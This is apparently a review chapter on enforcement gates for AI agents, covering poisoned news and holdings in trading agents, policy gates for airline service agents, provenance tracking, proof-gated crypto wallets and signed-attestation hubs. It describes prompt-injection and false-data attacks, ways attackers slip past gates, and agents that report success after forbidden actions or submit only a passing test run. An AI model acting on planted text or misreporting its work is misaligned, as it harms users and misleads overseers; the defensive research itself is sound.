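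A review period at the deployment gate helps only if the release waits for it or the company can undo the release. Suppose colleagues have 24 hours to object to an AI agent's report that all tests passed. If the gate releases the software immediately and someone objects an hour later, the company can bring back the old version, but it can't restore customer data that the new one has deleted or recall emails it has sent. The gate should hold releases that could have irreversible effects like these until the period ends, and somebody must be assigned to check the report during that time.

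## AI agents and their checks given false records: TradeTrap and later studies

In December 2025, researchers reported that an AI trading agent had lost 61% of its money in a simulated month because it read a false record of its own holdings. Nobody had changed its instructions or the market prices. In the earlier cases, investigators had to work out afterwards what false facts had done to a smart contract, but experimenters can run the same month with true records and again with false ones, then compare the results. Studies from 2026 also put gates between agents and their tools, which gives some idea of how much a fixed rule helps when the data may be false.

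### False news, prices and holdings

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) divided a trading agent into four parts: gathering prices and news, choosing a strategy, keeping records of holdings and trades, and placing orders. They report results from disrupting each of the first three separately.

TradeTrap tested two kinds of agent. In an adaptive agent, the language model decides which tool to use next. A procedural agent always goes through the same stages of analysis, decision and order, with a language model making the judgements at each stage. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large US stocks at historical prices from one October. Nine measures covered returns, risk and how much of the money went into a single stock. The table shows total returns for the month.

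| False information | Adaptive agent, true → false | Procedural agent, true → false |
|---|---|---|
| News stories | 11.6% → 5.3% | 5.8% with false news |
| History of trades | 7.8% → 1.9% | 1.0% → −0.2% |
| Current holdings | 7.8% → 9.8% | 0.9% → −61.0% |

The adaptive agent earned less when its news included false stories than when it had no news (7.8%). It also took bigger risks with news, whether the stories were true or false. Its largest holding averaged more than 40% of the portfolio, compared with 26% without news.

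Yan and colleagues interpret the procedural agent's 5.8% as a sign that following a fixed sequence of steps reduces the effect of false news. The evidence for this is thin, because they report no run of that agent with true news, and its undisturbed return in the other tests was only about 1%.

In another test, the adaptive agent received false prices as well as false news. The feed showed Microsoft and Apple losing about 60% in a day, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on what looked like a bargain. When the feed showed a recovery the next day, it sold everything. A day later it did nothing because it reasoned as if it still owned the Apple shares, an error the model made on its own.

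The largest loss came from false holdings. The record showed the procedural agent a constant number of shares in one stock, however many it sold, so it kept selling. The simulation allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares that must later be bought back), and the stock was rising. For example, if an agent holds 20 shares and wants 10, but the record always shows 20, it sells 10 shares every day instead of once, and after 20 days it owes 180. Each sale increased the error in the record, whereas a false price at a lending contract distorts each decision separately.

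The adaptive agent kept buying one stock because the record always showed that it held none. Its return rose to 9.8% because the market was going up, so someone who checked only the profits would have seen nothing wrong. But its largest holding grew from 39% of the portfolio to 63%, and a fall in that stock would have caused a large loss.

Simple bookkeeping would have caught both errors. Today's holdings should equal yesterday's holdings plus purchases minus sales, and the simulation kept a correct trade log, which the agent did not consult. The false trading history would have been harder to catch, because the invented trades looked genuine and might have passed this check. Comparing them with the broker's records would still have exposed them.

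### How far the trading results carry

The simulation covered one month of a rising market and left out trading costs. The tables give no range across repeated runs, so small differences mean little. The 61% loss is too large to dismiss as noise, but it also depended on the lack of an effective limit on the agent's positions, which averaged more than six times its capital. A real broker would normally demand collateral and refuse further orders well before that point.

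Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* that tests like those in *TradeTrap* assume the attacker has access to the agent's own systems. They studied an attacker who can only publish false material on the web. Their trading system consisted of several language models in different roles, and they ran it on bitcoin and four US stocks over the first quarter of 2026. When a tenth of the news items were false, the system switched to the decision the attacker wanted in 19% to 22% of the cases where it would otherwise have decided differently.

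A changed decision often cost nothing, and each attempt with false news raised the final value of a $100,000 portfolio by an average of $4. Sustained interference was more expensive. A version of the system that decided by majority vote beat simply holding the same assets by 12.3 percentage points without false news, but by only 0.3 points with it.

The vote gave uneven protection, because a majority protects a decision only when the honest voters mostly agree. Three language models acted as analysts, and the attacker corrupted the news that one of them read. An attacker who wanted the system to sell succeeded in only 0.7% of the possible cases, compared with 44% for one who wanted it to buy. On many days one of the two honest analysts already favoured buying, so the false vote completed a majority. False price reports can similarly move a median within the range of honest reports.

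### Small rules that read a database

None of these trading systems had a gate that checked a fixed rule against independent records. *Reason Less, Verify More* (July 2026) tests simple gates in a simulated airline's customer service. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. If an agent cancels a ticket that the customer isn't allowed to cancel, no error appears and the agent may report success. Such silent errors made up 78% of the failures in the study.

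The gates are four short programs that examine the proposed call and the current database before the agent changes anything. One refuses cancellations that the fare, timing or insurance doesn't allow. The others check baggage charges, refuse changes to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before altering it. Each refusal includes a reason, so the agent can try something else.

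With the gates, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, completed 42.0% of tasks correctly, up from 29.6%. A second set of runs, three times as large, gave almost the same improvement. The share of tasks that the agent got right in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test. The gates made the agents more useful here because a forbidden change to the database also counted as a failed task. Gates often make agents less useful, as the AgentDojo results in the introduction show.

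Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation rule, which blocked 161 calls, none of which the agent should have made. The baggage rule blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. Both rules read the same accurate database, so the baggage rule's errors came from the rule itself, not from false data. A gate's record of refusals therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

A correct refusal doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In one task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted solution. The gates also fail open, meaning that if one crashes, the call goes through. This keeps a programming error from blocking good calls, but it means a missing or malformed record could disable the check.

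In one task, a customer gives a false account to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while each version without it succeeded at most once in 16. The gate read the booking from the database and ignored the customer's account. The study did not test a false booking record. If someone had altered the entry that the cancellation rule uses, the gate would have approved the cancellation every time.

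Some rules depend on facts that no record contains. Palumbo and colleagues built a gate for the same airline benchmark, and some of its rules depend on the customer's stated reason for cancelling. The gate can enforce the policy for each reason, but it can't verify that the reason is true.

### Fixed criteria and a false invoice

Hand-written rules suit an airline desk, where the tasks are known in advance, but a personal assistant's tasks are harder to predict and may range from paying a bill to summarising emails. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a gate from Google that gets a new set of rules for each request. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent reads any emails or web pages, so an attacker who plants text in an email cannot influence the initial rules.

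The rules can still refer to what the agent finds later. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices. It may then pay only Acme, and only an amount that matches an invoice. Tiffany and colleagues accept that the list could contain false entries, but they argue that such data are "merely input to a fixed policy check", so an attacker may change the data the gate checks but not the criteria it applies.

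The argument is right about the criteria, and protecting them is valuable because someone who could rewrite them could send any amount to anyone. But the decision also depends on the record. If the real invoice is for $400 and somebody adds a false one for $40,000 in Acme's name, the rule allows a payment of $40,000 even though nobody rewrote it, just as nobody rewrote the lending rules at Mango or Bonzo Lend.

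How much damage a false record can do depends on which conditions use it. Suppose a gate allows an action *a* only if it satisfies both *F*(*a*), which depends only on the action, and *D*(*a*, *r*), which also depends on the reported state *r*. Every action the gate allows then satisfies *F*(*a*), whatever *r* contains. The table applies this to the invoice, with a spending limit added.

| Condition | What the gate reads | With a false invoice on the list |
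|---|---|---|
| Agent has read the invoices first | The gate's own log | Still holds |
| Payee is Acme | The user's request | Still holds |
| Amount matches an invoice | The list of invoices | Allows a wrong amount |
| Amount is at most $1,000 | A fixed number | Still holds |

The limit prevents the false invoice from leading to a $40,000 payment, although a false invoice for $900 would pass. The money would still go to Acme, provided the record of Acme's bank details is correct.

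Other requests depend more on the record. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, both the payee and the amount come from the transaction history, so a false entry could change both. Ambiguous requests create a similar risk. If the user asks for a reply to Bob and the inbox contains messages from two people named Bob, the rules allow a reply to either, even if one is an attacker.

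Outside data do shape the rules in one situation, when a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. *Sapien* waits until the agent has fetched the list, then has the language model write rules for the tasks on it. Tiffany and colleagues reason that the user has agreed to whatever tasks the page lists, so following it reflects what the user wanted. That is fair if only the user can edit the page, but anyone else who can edit it can also decide what the agent may do.

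*Sapien* tested the gate by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent and checking whether the rules would permit any series of actions that achieved the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the rules blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83% to 87% for a plain list of permitted tools. On a benchmark of longer tasks, they blocked 65% of 212 attacks, twice as many as the list. Agents completed nearly as many harmless tasks with the gate as without it. These figures describe what a hijacked agent could do under the rules. They don't measure what a false invoice could do, and *Sapien* assumes that the tools behave as their documentation says.

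Most of the attacks that got through concerned the meaning of text, such as the contents of a file the agent was allowed to write. A fixed rule can check the file's name and location, but deciding whether a summary is faithful takes judgement. *Sapien* can use a language model for such decisions, though planted text might mislead it. The model can only add refusals, so the other conditions still apply even if it is misled.

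### Where a value came from

Another approach is to record each piece of data's history, called its provenance. Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, keeps a graph of every message, tool call and result, with an arrow from each item to the later ones it may have influenced. Labels pass along these arrows, so an item is tainted if it came from an untrusted source or depends on a tainted item. If an agent reads a stranger's web page, summarises it and drafts an email from the summary, the email is tainted too. A rule can block the email from being sent outside the company if the email also depends on a secret file.

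Extra arrows cause unnecessary refusals, and a missing arrow can hide a real danger. The results also depend on how a rule uses the graph. On AgentDojo, one version blocked any consequential action once untrusted material had entered the agent's context, and agents completed only 33% of harmless tasks. The version behind the results in the introduction checked whether the user had asked for the action and where its main details came from, and agents completed nearly twice as many. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under both versions.

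Provenance checks also work well for confirming that a required step took place. In a system that looks up drug information, a rule required agents to get a supervisor's approval before they opened a government database. Agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials without the rule and none with it, and their answers were just as accurate. The rule accepted only an approval from the current session, so an agent couldn't reuse an old one.

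The same method suits the deployment gate. In the coding case study mentioned in the introduction, the graph let the gate confirm that security scans had covered every recent edit. A graph could likewise show that the tests ran after the last change, or that the agent had edited the tests, but not whether the tests are any good.

Provenance records where a value came from, not whether it is true. A complete history of the $99 price for Nostra's token would have included a real website and a real trading pool. Palumbo and colleagues list accurate facts among the conditions for their guarantee, so they don't claim that provenance establishes truth.

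News has the same problem. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave AI models four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In one, a false press release about the company Emulex wiped out $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Another was posted from the Associated Press's own Twitter account after someone hacked it in 2013. They conclude that checking only the source's name would probably have let all four through.

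A provenance graph becomes more useful once somebody discovers a false value, because it can identify every later action that may have depended on that value. The company then knows which payments or releases to review. If the graph reaches back far enough, it could also show that two apparently separate reports came from the same source.

### Limits that do not read the false data

Wang and Saxena's main experiment shows what gates can still prevent after false information has misled the agents. They also reviewed 15 published designs for AI trading agents. Seven had public code, and none of those enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model.

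To test how well such limits work, Wang and Saxena gave models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google an unsourced headline saying that a company was under investigation. The models sold in 77% to 100% of cases, and they nearly always sold the whole position. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which 400 agents each held 300 shares of one stock and followed the models' measured behaviour. The table gives the average deepest fall in the price for agents that behaved like the DeepSeek model. The second column covers a case with no false news, in which a large investor sells shares over ten minutes.

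| Gate outside the model | False headline | Large sale, no false news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| Second source must confirm the news | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| Limits on position and loss | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Trading halt after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Halt and limits together | 1.1% | 2.6% |

Without any agents, the large sale alone lowered the price by 2.6%. The halt therefore prevented all the extra damage the agents did in that case, and most of the damage from the false headline. The halt and the limits read prices and holdings from the broker, so text that misled the model had no direct effect on them, and the halt didn't need to recognise the headline as false.

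A second source worked best against the false headline, but only while it was independent. When half the agents received a false confirmation, the price fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs. When the halt and limits were also in place, the price did not fall that far in any run.

The action a limit triggers matters as much as where the limit is set. In these tests, the loss limit stopped the agent from trading. When Wang and Saxena instead had the limit sell an agent's shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales pushed other agents past their own limits. Aave's borrowers also faced forced sales because of a safety measure. When the facts are in doubt, blocking further action is usually the safer response.

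In quiet markets, the halt stopped trading unnecessarily up to 2.4 times an hour on average, depending on the model. A looser setting reduced these false halts but gave slightly weaker protection. The crashes depended on many agents selling the same stock within about four minutes. When agents made decisions at varying intervals of one to ten minutes, the false headline caused a crash in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%, and in 97% of runs with 600 agents.

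These limits would not have protected the agent in *TradeTrap* if they had relied on the same false holdings. A cap on short positions would have allowed each day's sale because the false record showed that the agent still held plenty of shares. The same cap applied to the correct trade log would have stopped the selling early. A position limit therefore needs its own source of holdings, such as a statement signed by a broker whose systems the agent cannot alter. Even a correct statement may be out of date by the time the order goes through.

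## Facts that change between the check and the action: Proof-Gated Signing, 2026

Suppose two people have approved a release when the deployment gate checks the record at 2:00. One of them withdraws approval at 2:01, and the software goes out at 2:02. The record was accurate at 2:00 and the rule was sound, but the software went out with only one approval. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a fact is true when a program checks it but no longer true when the program acts on it. For AI agents with cryptocurrency wallets, *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a gate that makes the last check part of the transaction itself.

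In this case, the report *r* matches the true state of the world when the gate checks it, but that state changes before the action runs. A more accurate feed would not help. This differs from a stale record, which is already wrong when the gate reads it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* gives the example of a checker that certifies a change to a company's servers as safe. Another process may then alter the servers' security rules before anyone uses the certificate.

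MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, has covered the problem since 2006. It advises programmers to lock a resource before checking it, so that nobody can change it until the program has finished. If they can't, it recommends shortening the gap between check and use, but warns that this "will not fix the problem" and only makes an attack harder. The gap tends to be long for AI agents, because a language model may take several seconds or more to decide how to act on what it has read.

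### Agents that act on what they read earlier

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 66 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark that each need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an earlier call reads something that a later call assumes has not changed, as when an agent finds a free hour in a calendar and then books it. These are tasks where an error could occur, whether or not one did.

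Three defences were tested on an agent that used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage risky sequences of steps, and reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second watched for pairs of tool calls that a language model had marked as risky after reading the tools' descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, but only 14% of those the agent planned. The third combined two calls into one tool, so the model did not run between them. This cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

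With all three in place, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. Both counts are far below the 55 vulnerable plans, perhaps because they include only what the monitor detected. Fusing was the most useful, but it suits only steps where the model doesn't need to reason about the first result before making the second call.

Web pages cause similar trouble because they can change while an agent decides where to click. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents, and all ten failed on at least one kind of page change, such as a price that rose after the agent had read it. Warning the agent in its instructions made no measurable difference. A program that looked for changes just before each action stopped the failures in all 14 test cases, but it left a gap of about 0.13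 seconds between the check and the action because browsers offer no way to do both in a single step.

An approval can also become outdated before the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent went on to do. In the other five, the approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed. For example, one product let an agent run a script that somebody had rewritten after the user approved it.

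Santos-Grueiro also gave five models tasks in which someone withdrew an approval, or changed a fact it depended on, partway through. The instructions allowed the model to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. For four of the models, the table shows how many of 36 runs ended in an unauthorised change.

| Model | No notice of the change | Notice sent to the agent |
|---|---|---|
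| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 |

The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, but a notice helps only if somebody sends it in time. When notices were used, Qwen failed mostly because it sent the final request before the notice could arrive. When the service checked the approval in the same step as making the change, it refused every unauthorised request. That result was certain in advance, since the service and the study used the same rule, but it shows that the protection doesn't depend on the model paying attention.

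### What to check again

A final check can test either whether anything has changed or whether the action is still safe. Databases often give each record a version number that rises with every edit, so a gate can block the action if the number has changed since the earlier check. This is simple, but it also blocks an action after a harmless edit, such as a note added for auditors.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on 16 kinds of infrastructure work, such as restarting jobs and deleting unused files. They changed the database just before the agent's action took effect. In 1,600 trials with harmless changes, a gate that compared version numbers blocked 80% of the actions. A gate that refused actions after any change anywhere in the system blocked all of them. A gate that re-tested the safety conditions blocked none. All three stopped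 every unsafe action that the conditions covered.

The gate that re-tested conditions did worse with dangers missing from its list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues tried five, including an expired approval, and the gate let all five through. Comparing version numbers would have blocked three of them, because those changes altered the record in question. Re-testing conditions is therefore better for routine work if the list is good, but comparing version numbers gives some protection when the list omits a condition.

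The source of the version number also matters. In one arrangement, the gate used the number the agent wrote in its request, and unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of cases. Some models often wrote a different number from the one they had seen, and sometimes it happened to match that of the changed record. When the software around the agent recorded the number instead, no unsafe changes got through under the tested conditions.

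The deployment gate works best if it counts the approvals in the same database operation that starts the release. This is difficult if approvals and releases are in separate systems. For that case, Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval system issue a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. This shortens the gap between the check and the action but doesn't close it, because the permit remains usable until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval.

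### From a simulation to conditions the wallet enforces

A blockchain transaction can remove the gap between the check and the action for any fact recorded on that chain. As with flash loans, the network records either all of a transaction's steps or none of them, and nobody else's transaction can come between those steps. Ghosh uses this to protect a wallet that is itself a smart contract.

The agent can propose any transaction, including one that planted text has misled it into proposing, but it cannot sign one because the gate holds the signing key. Many wallets already check a transaction before signing, with a list of allowed actions, a language model that reviews the request, or a simulation that previews the result. All of these checks describe the blockchain as it was when they ran. Before the transaction runs, another trader may move the price, a contract's owner may replace its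 code, or a token's owner may raise its transfer fee. Ghosh calls such changes "state drift".

The gate first runs the proposed transaction on a local copy of the blockchain and records what happens to the wallet. It immediately rejects the transaction if money would go to an account not on the approved list, if an untrusted contract would keep permission to take tokens, if the wallet would lose ownership of a contract, or if tokens without a known price would move in or out.

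Next it tests the spending policy. Let *V* be the value the wallet sends out, and *L* the value it loses once the gate has counted what comes back. Neither includes approved payments. In the tests, the policy required

*L* ≤ 0.03 × *V* + $25,

and also limited the total loss in one session to $5,000. The 3% leaves room for ordinary trading costs.

Prices are uncertain, so the gate requires the policy to hold for every price within 0.5% of the reported one. It uses a solver, a program that either finds values that break a formula or proves that none exist. If the solver finds such values, the gate refuses the transaction and gives them as the reason. Ghosh concedes that testing the most extreme prices would be enough for this policy, but a solver can also handle more complicated ones.

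Suppose the agent wants to exchange 10,000 USDC for ether, which has a reported price of $2,500, and the simulation shows the wallet receiving 3.96 ether. At the reported prices, the wallet loses $100. In the worst case within the band, USDC is really worth $1.005 and ether $2,487.50. The loss is then about $200, below the limit of $326.50, so the transaction satisfies the policy.

The gate turns the simulated result into conditions. The wallet may not send more than it did in the simulation, it must receive at least 99% of the simulated amount, and no other tracked balance may fall. In the example, it may send at most 10,000 USDC and must receive at least 3.9204 ether. The solver must then prove that *every* result that meets these conditions also satisfies the policy. The worst result is a loss of $298, which is below the limit. If the proof had failed, the gate would have tried again without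 the 1% tolerance, and refused if that failed too.

Finally, the gate signs the transaction together with its conditions. The wallet records its balances, carries out the steps and compares the new balances with the conditions. If someone has moved the market so that the exchange would deliver only 3.5 ether, the wallet cancels everything and loses only the network fee.

Ghosh's theorem covers any transaction that completes after the solver's proof has succeeded. The transaction's actual effect on the wallet's balances satisfies the policy at every price in the band. Each approved payee has also received at least the amount the gate counted as a payment, no permission the gate checked exceeds its limit, and the wallet still owns its contracts. All this holds whatever else changed on the blockchain after the simulation, because a transaction can complete only if it meets every condition, and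 the solver has already proved that meeting them satisfies the policy.

An audit led to the condition about payees. Some tokens deduct a fee from each transfer. An early version of the gate counted the amount the wallet meant to pay, so a token's owner could take part of a payment without the gate treating it as a loss. The wallet's balance still falls by the expected amount, so only checking what the payee received can reveal the problem.

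### Results on 260 scripted scenarios

Ghosh tested the gate on a simulated blockchain, with a wallet holding about $1.85 million. The test used 140 harmful scenarios, ten from each of 14 families, and 120 harmless ones from 12 families. A scenario counted as harmful if, without any defence, an attacker gained more than $1 or took over a contract the wallet owned, or if the wallet's money was destroyed. This definition did not depend on the gate's policy.

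| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Fixed list of allowed actions | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check only | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full gate without the payee check | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Full gate | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, someone changed the state of the blockchain after the check. Simulation alone missed all 50 because each simulation was accurate when it ran. The fixed list missed 40 because the contracts involved were on it. With the full gate, no attacker gained anything. The wallet cancelled 40 of the transactions, and the other 10 completed normally.

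Those ten are the harder test, because the attacker could read the wallet's conditions before the transaction ran. The attacker searched for a way to worsen the agent's price within the 1% tolerance and found none that was profitable after trading fees. Without the gate, the same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 each time. Ghosh notes that the result depends on the sizes of the market and the trade, and that in general such an attacker could take up to about 1% of what the wallet expects to receive. A smaller tolerance would reduce that loss but also cancel more honest transactions when prices move slightly.

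Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review the transactions in 120 of the scenarios. The model prevented 58.3% of the attacks, whether or not it saw the simulation, compared with 93.3% for the gate. The simulation helped it recognise a fake exchange, but made it worse at stopping attacks in which an exchange's owner replaces its code after the check. It approved that attack in two of five cases without the simulation and in all five with it. Five cases are very few, but a plausible explanation is that the simulation had shown a harmless transaction. The model's one advantage over the gate was that it objected to large trades with no minimum price before anyone had tried to exploit them.

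The full gate takes a fraction of a second to decide, and the extra checks add about 46% to the typical network fee in these tests. On Ethereum that is between ten cents and $3, depending on how busy the network is. An attacker can still make the agent's transactions fail repeatedly, which wastes fees and time.

### Small losses and refused trades

All nine harmful scenarios that the gate failed to prevent came from one family. The agent made 20 to 30 exchanges with a dishonest trading pool, and each lost about 1.8% of its value. The policy allows losses of up to 3%, so no check of a single transaction could distinguish these from ordinary trades on poor terms. The $5,000 limit on total losses in a session stopped them only after the attacker had gained between $4,530 and $4,760. Without the gate, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800. The limit resets each session, so an attacker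 who could repeat this in ten sessions might take more than $45,000.

The limit also affects honest users, because ordinary fees count towards it. In five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, 183 of the 200 passed, and the limit caused nine of the refusals.

In the main test, the gate blocked three harmless transactions, all exchanges of more than $100,000. They cost between 2.2% and 2.6%, which was within the policy's limit at the reported prices but over it at the worst prices in the band. Legitimate bridges deliver the tokens on another blockchain, so the wallet shows only a large loss. The gate would also block these transfers unless the owner added a rule for approved bridges.

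Ghosh designed both the gate and the scenarios, and stresses that 93.6% is not an estimate of how the gate would perform against real attackers. The figure depends heavily on the choice of families. Leaving out the family of small losses would have raised it to 100%, and adding a second family with the same results would have lowered it to 88%. The results for each family are more informative, particularly the 50 cases of changed state, where the theorem explains why the wallet cancelled harmful transactions. Ghosh did not replay real thefts or measure how often the state changes between simulation and execution in practice, so the size of the problem this gate solves is unknown.

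### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the gate and the wallet contract work correctly and that the agent cannot access the signing key. It covers only assets that the gate tracks, and not permissions signed outside a transaction. It also depends on facts and choices that the solver cannot check.

One is the policy. If the owner puts a thief's address on the list of approved payees, the gate will count payments to the thief as legitimate, up to that payee's limit. Other enforcement mechanisms share this weakness with Ghosh's gate. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumed the policy's author was honest, and that none dealt with mistakes in writing the policy.

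Another assumption is that tokens report balances accurately. A token is a smart contract, and the wallet gets its balance by querying that contract. A contract could falsely report 100 tokens when the wallet can use none of them. The gate reduces this risk by refusing to send or receive tokens that are not on its price list, so the owner only has to vet the tokens on the list.

The proof also requires the true price to be within 0.5% of the reported one, which is demanding even when nobody is cheating. Chainlink's *ETH / USD*, the page for a widely used ether feed, lists an update threshold of 0.5%. The price on the blockchain can lag the market by that much before an update, so if a gate relied on this feed, normal delay could use up the whole band and leave no room for other errors. A wider band would be safer, but the gate would then refuse more honest trades.

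The price must stay within the band until the transaction runs, because the wallet's conditions check only token amounts, not the current price. Suppose ether falls by 5% on other exchanges just after the check, while the exchange the agent uses still delivers 3.96 ether for 10,000 USDC. The conditions hold and the transaction completes, but the ether is now worth $9,405. The wallet has lost $595, well above the policy's limit. If the wallet also read an up-to-date price at execution, it could cancel the trade.

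Reading the price again at execution does not help if the price was false from the start. Suppose a feed reports $100 for a token worth $1, and the agent proposes to buy 100 of these tokens for 10,000 USDC. The simulation shows the wallet sending $10,000 and receiving tokens with a reported value of $10,000, so the solver proves that the policy holds. At execution, the wallet receives all 100 tokens, and every condition is met. The wallet has paid $10,000 for tokens worth $100, and a second reading would not have prevented this because the feed still reports $100.

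None of Ghosh's 14 attack families included a false price. The tests kept reported prices fixed and used them to measure the attackers' gains, so the results don't show how the gate would perform with a price feed like those at Mango, Nostra or Bonzo Lend.

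## Signed evidence required before an AI agent acts: the attestation hub, 2026

Ghosh's wallet can check its own balances because they are on the blockchain. Other facts, such as whether a program passed its tests or whether a patient takes a conflicting drug, are held in other systems, so a gate needs somebody to vouch for them. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a gate that accepts such facts only as signed statements from separate authorities. The AI agent can plan freely, but it can't carry out designated high-risk actions itself. It has to collect the statements and submit them to a central service, the hub, which applies a fixed rule.

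The idea comes from human institutions. Nobody supervises a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a different source. Salfeld-Nebgen has published proof-of-concept code, but no test against attackers. Nobody else seems to have published a test or deployment of the design, so the case for it is still theoretical.

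### The agent as courier

The agent first declares an intent, such as releasing a program to customers. The hub replies with a random identifier and a list of the statements it needs. The agent then contacts each authority, which checks one condition and signs its answer with its own key. When the agent has submitted all the statements, the hub applies the rule. If the rule is satisfied, the hub either performs the action or issues a signed permit for that action alone.

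In the software example, the hub needs statements from three authorities and allows a release only if all six conditions hold.

| Authority | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Test service | The tests passed, and they ran at least 80% of the code |
| Code review system | At least two people approved, and no comments are unresolved |
| Security scanner | No critical vulnerabilities and no high-severity ones |

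Before it applies the rule, the hub checks the statements themselves:

1. *Signature.* Each signature must match the public key that the hub has on file for that authority.
2. *Intent.* Each statement must contain the identifier that the hub issued for this request.
3. *Expiry.* The agent must submit each statement before it expires.
4. *Completeness.* No required statement may be missing.

Suppose the test service signs a statement, valid until 12:05, that the tests passed and covered 94.2% of the code. The hub refuses if the agent submits the statement at 12:06 or attaches it to another release, which has a different identifier. The agent can't edit the statement because the signature covers the identifier, the expiry time and the results.

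A scanner that never ran also blocks the release, because the rule requires a signed report of zero vulnerabilities.

Prescriptions work the same way and require statements from the patient's health record, a drug interaction service and the US register of people licensed to prescribe controlled drugs. If a patient has transferred from elsewhere, the hub must also have already released the patient's medical records. The hub signs a receipt for each completed action, and rules for later actions can require that receipt. When a condition involves a calculation, such as a dose, the agent may run approved code and submit a proof that the code ran correctly.

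### Compared with a gate that relies on the agent's word

Some gates use no outside source. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes one that reads only the proposed call and a signed list of the agent's permissions and limits. Its sample rule for refunds compares the amount with a maximum and the reason with a list of accepted reasons. The gate can safely take the amount from the agent because the amount is part of the action, so if the agent writes $50, the customer gets $50. But the reason is a claim about the world, and the agent could write any reason on the list, whether or not it is true.

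Fixed limits of this kind can still be very effective. In a live test with a $5,000 bounty, attackers succeeded in manipulating the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a similar group failed in all 879 attempts under a strict one. The gate's median decision time was 53 milliseconds. However, the gate can't enforce "release only if the tests passed" unless it relies on the agent's own report of the test results.

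With the hub, the agent can't write its own evidence because it doesn't have the authorities' keys. Accountants call this separation of duties, meaning that the person who makes a payment shouldn't also confirm that it was due. The agent also can't reuse an approval from an earlier release.

The hub records each decision with the original signed statements, so an auditor can recheck the signatures and run the rule again. Each log entry includes a hash that depends on the earlier entries, so if someone changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. An auditor should keep a copy of a recent hash outside the company, because an operator who controls the whole log could otherwise change an entry and recompute the hashes from that point on. Rerunning the rule confirms only that the hub applied it correctly to the statements it received.

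The agent still chooses which statements to submit. Suppose a faulty program passes its tests 10% of the time because some of them depend on timing. If the agent runs the tests 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is about 88%, and the agent can submit that pass without the failures. This can happen without an attacker, since agents often retry failed steps. The test service could prevent it by signing only one result for each version of the software, or by including the number of failed runs in its statement. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a similar design in which the system's own collector gathers the evidence instead of the agent.

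### Who runs each authority, and what it reads

The hub verifies who signed a statement, but not whether the statement is true. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges this and lists the integrity and independence of the authorities, and the safety of their keys, among the assumptions the whole design depends on. He and Yu also name "signed false evidence" from a compromised source as a remaining risk. How far an authority's signature can be trusted therefore depends on who runs the authority and where it gets its information. The proposal does not specify these arrangements; the table gives typical ones.

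| Authority | Who runs it | What it reads | Possible influence on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test service | The company that uses the agent | The program and its tests | The agent may be able to edit the tests |
| Code review system | The company or its hosting provider | Approvals from user accounts | An administrator can create accounts |
| Security scanner | An outside supplier | The code and a list of known flaws | The company's settings may exclude some files |
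| Health record | The hospital | Entries by staff | The agent may write some entries itself |
| Drug interaction service | An outside supplier | The patient's list of medicines | Whoever keeps the list may omit a drug |
| Licence register | A government agency | Its own records | Very little, but the register may be out of date |

The licence register is the only one that neither the agent nor its operator can easily influence. The three software authorities often belong to one company and may run on one hosting service, in which case a single administrator could affect all three. Three signatures then give much less protection than they seem to, as with price reports that share a source.

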